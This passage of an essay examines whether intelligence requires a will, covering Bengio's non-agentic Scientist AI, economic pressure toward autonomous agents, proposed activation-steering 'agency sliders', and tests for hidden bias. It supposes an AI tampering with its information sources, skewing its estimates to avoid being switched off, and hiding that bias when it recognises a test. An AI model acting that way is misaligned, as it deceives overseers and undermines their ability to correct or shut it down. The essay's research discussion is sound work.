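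Bengio and colleagues reply that reducing uncertainty can be the standard. In the lake example, the theories have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which is about 0.97 bits of uncertainty. A conclusive test for the factory's poison would remove all of it, while counting the dead fish would remove none if both theories predicted the same number. The system can recommend the poison test without caring whether the fish live. People could carry out the test, add the result to the data and start again.

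This works well when the choice is between ordinary experiments, but poisoning a second lake would also be very informative. A machine that chose experiments only for what they revealed would still have a goal, even if it cared about nothing else, and Bengio and colleagues recognise that it might tamper with its sources of information. They would exclude experiments that involve tampering and check the rest for harm. In 2026, they added that searches and other tools should serve only to make the answer to the current question more accurate.

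So the Scientist AI may need to choose, and to prefer better answers to worse ones. That is a minimal kind of wanting, and it resembles Land's will-to-think, perhaps more closely than its designers would like. They hope to leave out any preference about the world that the answers describe. Gwern's argument doesn't rule this out, because a system could be very good at deciding what to think about without caring what happens to lakes or museums.

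Some writers believe that intelligence requires some form of motivation. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) derives intelligence from four properties, including motivation, and describes planning as a motivated use of reasoning. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists curiosity, emotion and the ability to form goals of one's own. These views depend partly on how intelligence is defined. If it means success at achieving goals, a machine that makes brilliant plans but never pursues a goal has no intelligence, yet adding a few lines of code to carry out its plans would make it highly intelligent. The more interesting claim is that a machine without motivation could never *learn* enough to give brilliant answers, which researchers could test by trying to build one.

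### Why buyers want agents

Gwern's other argument is economic. Suppose a company makes 1,000 small decisions a day about prices and deliveries, using a machine that only advises. If a person takes five minutes to check each recommendation, the checking takes more than 83 hours a day, enough work for ten people. A competitor that lets its machine act saves those wages and responds sooner, so companies will buy the machine that acts even if the two are equally intelligent.

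Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination could solve this. They hope countries will agree on limits more easily if they can get many of AI's benefits, such as new medicines, without agents.

Their 2026 reply to the worry about competition is that the whole system can act even if the predictor doesn't. Ordinary code could search databases or run simulations, and the predictor would only estimate probabilities. This would make the design more competitive, but it would also bring back some of the agency it was meant to leave out, and the safety theorem doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes extending the work to agents as a current research direction.

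The AI market in 2026 fits Gwern's prediction, since the leading companies sell agents that work for hours without help. This shows that people will pay for such agents, but not that intelligence requires a will or that a system develops one once it is intelligent enough.

### Measuring agency apart from intelligence

If companies are going to build agents anyway, they might at least control how much agency each one has. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring it separately from intelligence. They complain that most tests of agents measure how many tasks an agent completes, which mixes the two together. They suggest three dimensions instead:

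- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across different tasks. A rigid programming assistant might insist on its favourite method even when the job calls for another.
- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds without asking people, by making reasonable assumptions.
- **Goal persistence** is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, by trying new approaches when old ones fail.

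An agent could be high on one of Boddy and Joseph's dimensions and low on another. They suggest that an agent running critical infrastructure might need a lot of persistence but little rigidity or independence, while a research assistant could safely have more independence. The dimensions cover parts of wanting, choosing and persisting, but not self-direction, and a rigid system might have very little of that.

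They propose to measure and adjust each dimension inside the model with "agency sliders". Researchers would first have the model work through scenarios that involve, say, persistence, and train a simple detector, or probe, to find the pattern in its internal activity that goes with it. While the model worked, a program would add some of that pattern to its activity, or take some away:

*new activity = old activity + α × pattern*

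A second probe would measure the current level of persistence, and the program would adjust α until the measurement matched a target between −1 and 1. Yida Chen and colleagues had already used a similar method to change a language model's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social class.

Boddy and Joseph report no experiments or results, and say that their approach still needs testing. It could fail because a probe might detect that a scenario is *about* persistence without detecting whether the model will persist. Even if the probe detects the right thing, changing it may have no effect, as Arghal and colleagues found when they changed a model's activity in single layers.

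Tests of behaviour have problems as well. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal from what it does, but only under strong assumptions, such as that it pursues the goal perfectly and behaves the same way in new surroundings. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a later test that scores systems for purpose. A system scores 0 if it only reacts, 1 if it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and 2 if it keeps to the goal within a single context or over a short period. A model with a poor memory could score low even if its drive to pursue the goal never weakened, so the score partly measures ability.

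The experiments that raised persistence by changing the instructions suggest that agency and ability can vary independently to some extent. With a slider, researchers could test this more exactly by turning persistence down in steps and, at each step, giving the model both long tasks and short questions that need skill but no persistence. If the model gave up sooner on the tasks but answered the questions as well as before, persistence would be separate from skill, at least in that model. If it got worse at both, either persistence and skill depend on the same mechanisms or the slider is too crude to separate them.

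### What success or failure would show

A successful Scientist AI would answer difficult scientific questions as well as the best agents, without ever biasing its answers to bring about a particular outcome. Researchers could test for such bias by asking about past events, whose outcomes no answer can affect. They could tell the system half the time that a high estimate would lead people to switch it off, and the other half that a low one would. If increasingly large versions gave the same estimates under both conditions, that would be strong evidence that wanting is separate from intelligence and processing power and doesn't come with them. A system that could recognise the test might hide its bias, so researchers would also have to look for bias inside the network.

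If the system's estimates were biased towards staying on, and the bias grew in larger versions, this would be the best support so far for the view that will comes with intelligence. Researchers would first have to rule out that a fault in preparing the data had let the system pick up the preference from human text. Without such a fault, the bias would be very hard to explain any other way, because the system's training never rewarded any consequence.

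The system might also turn out to be honest but not very clever. This may be because weighing theories takes too much computation, which would not be evidence about will. But suppose the system improved greatly once it could learn which experiments to run and which ideas to pursue, and still showed no preference about anything else. Intelligence would then require making choices and wanting good answers, but none of the ambitions that people fear.

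Commercial failure would be the least informative result. If a Scientist AI worked but nobody bought it, intellect and will would be separable, and people would have chosen to combine them.
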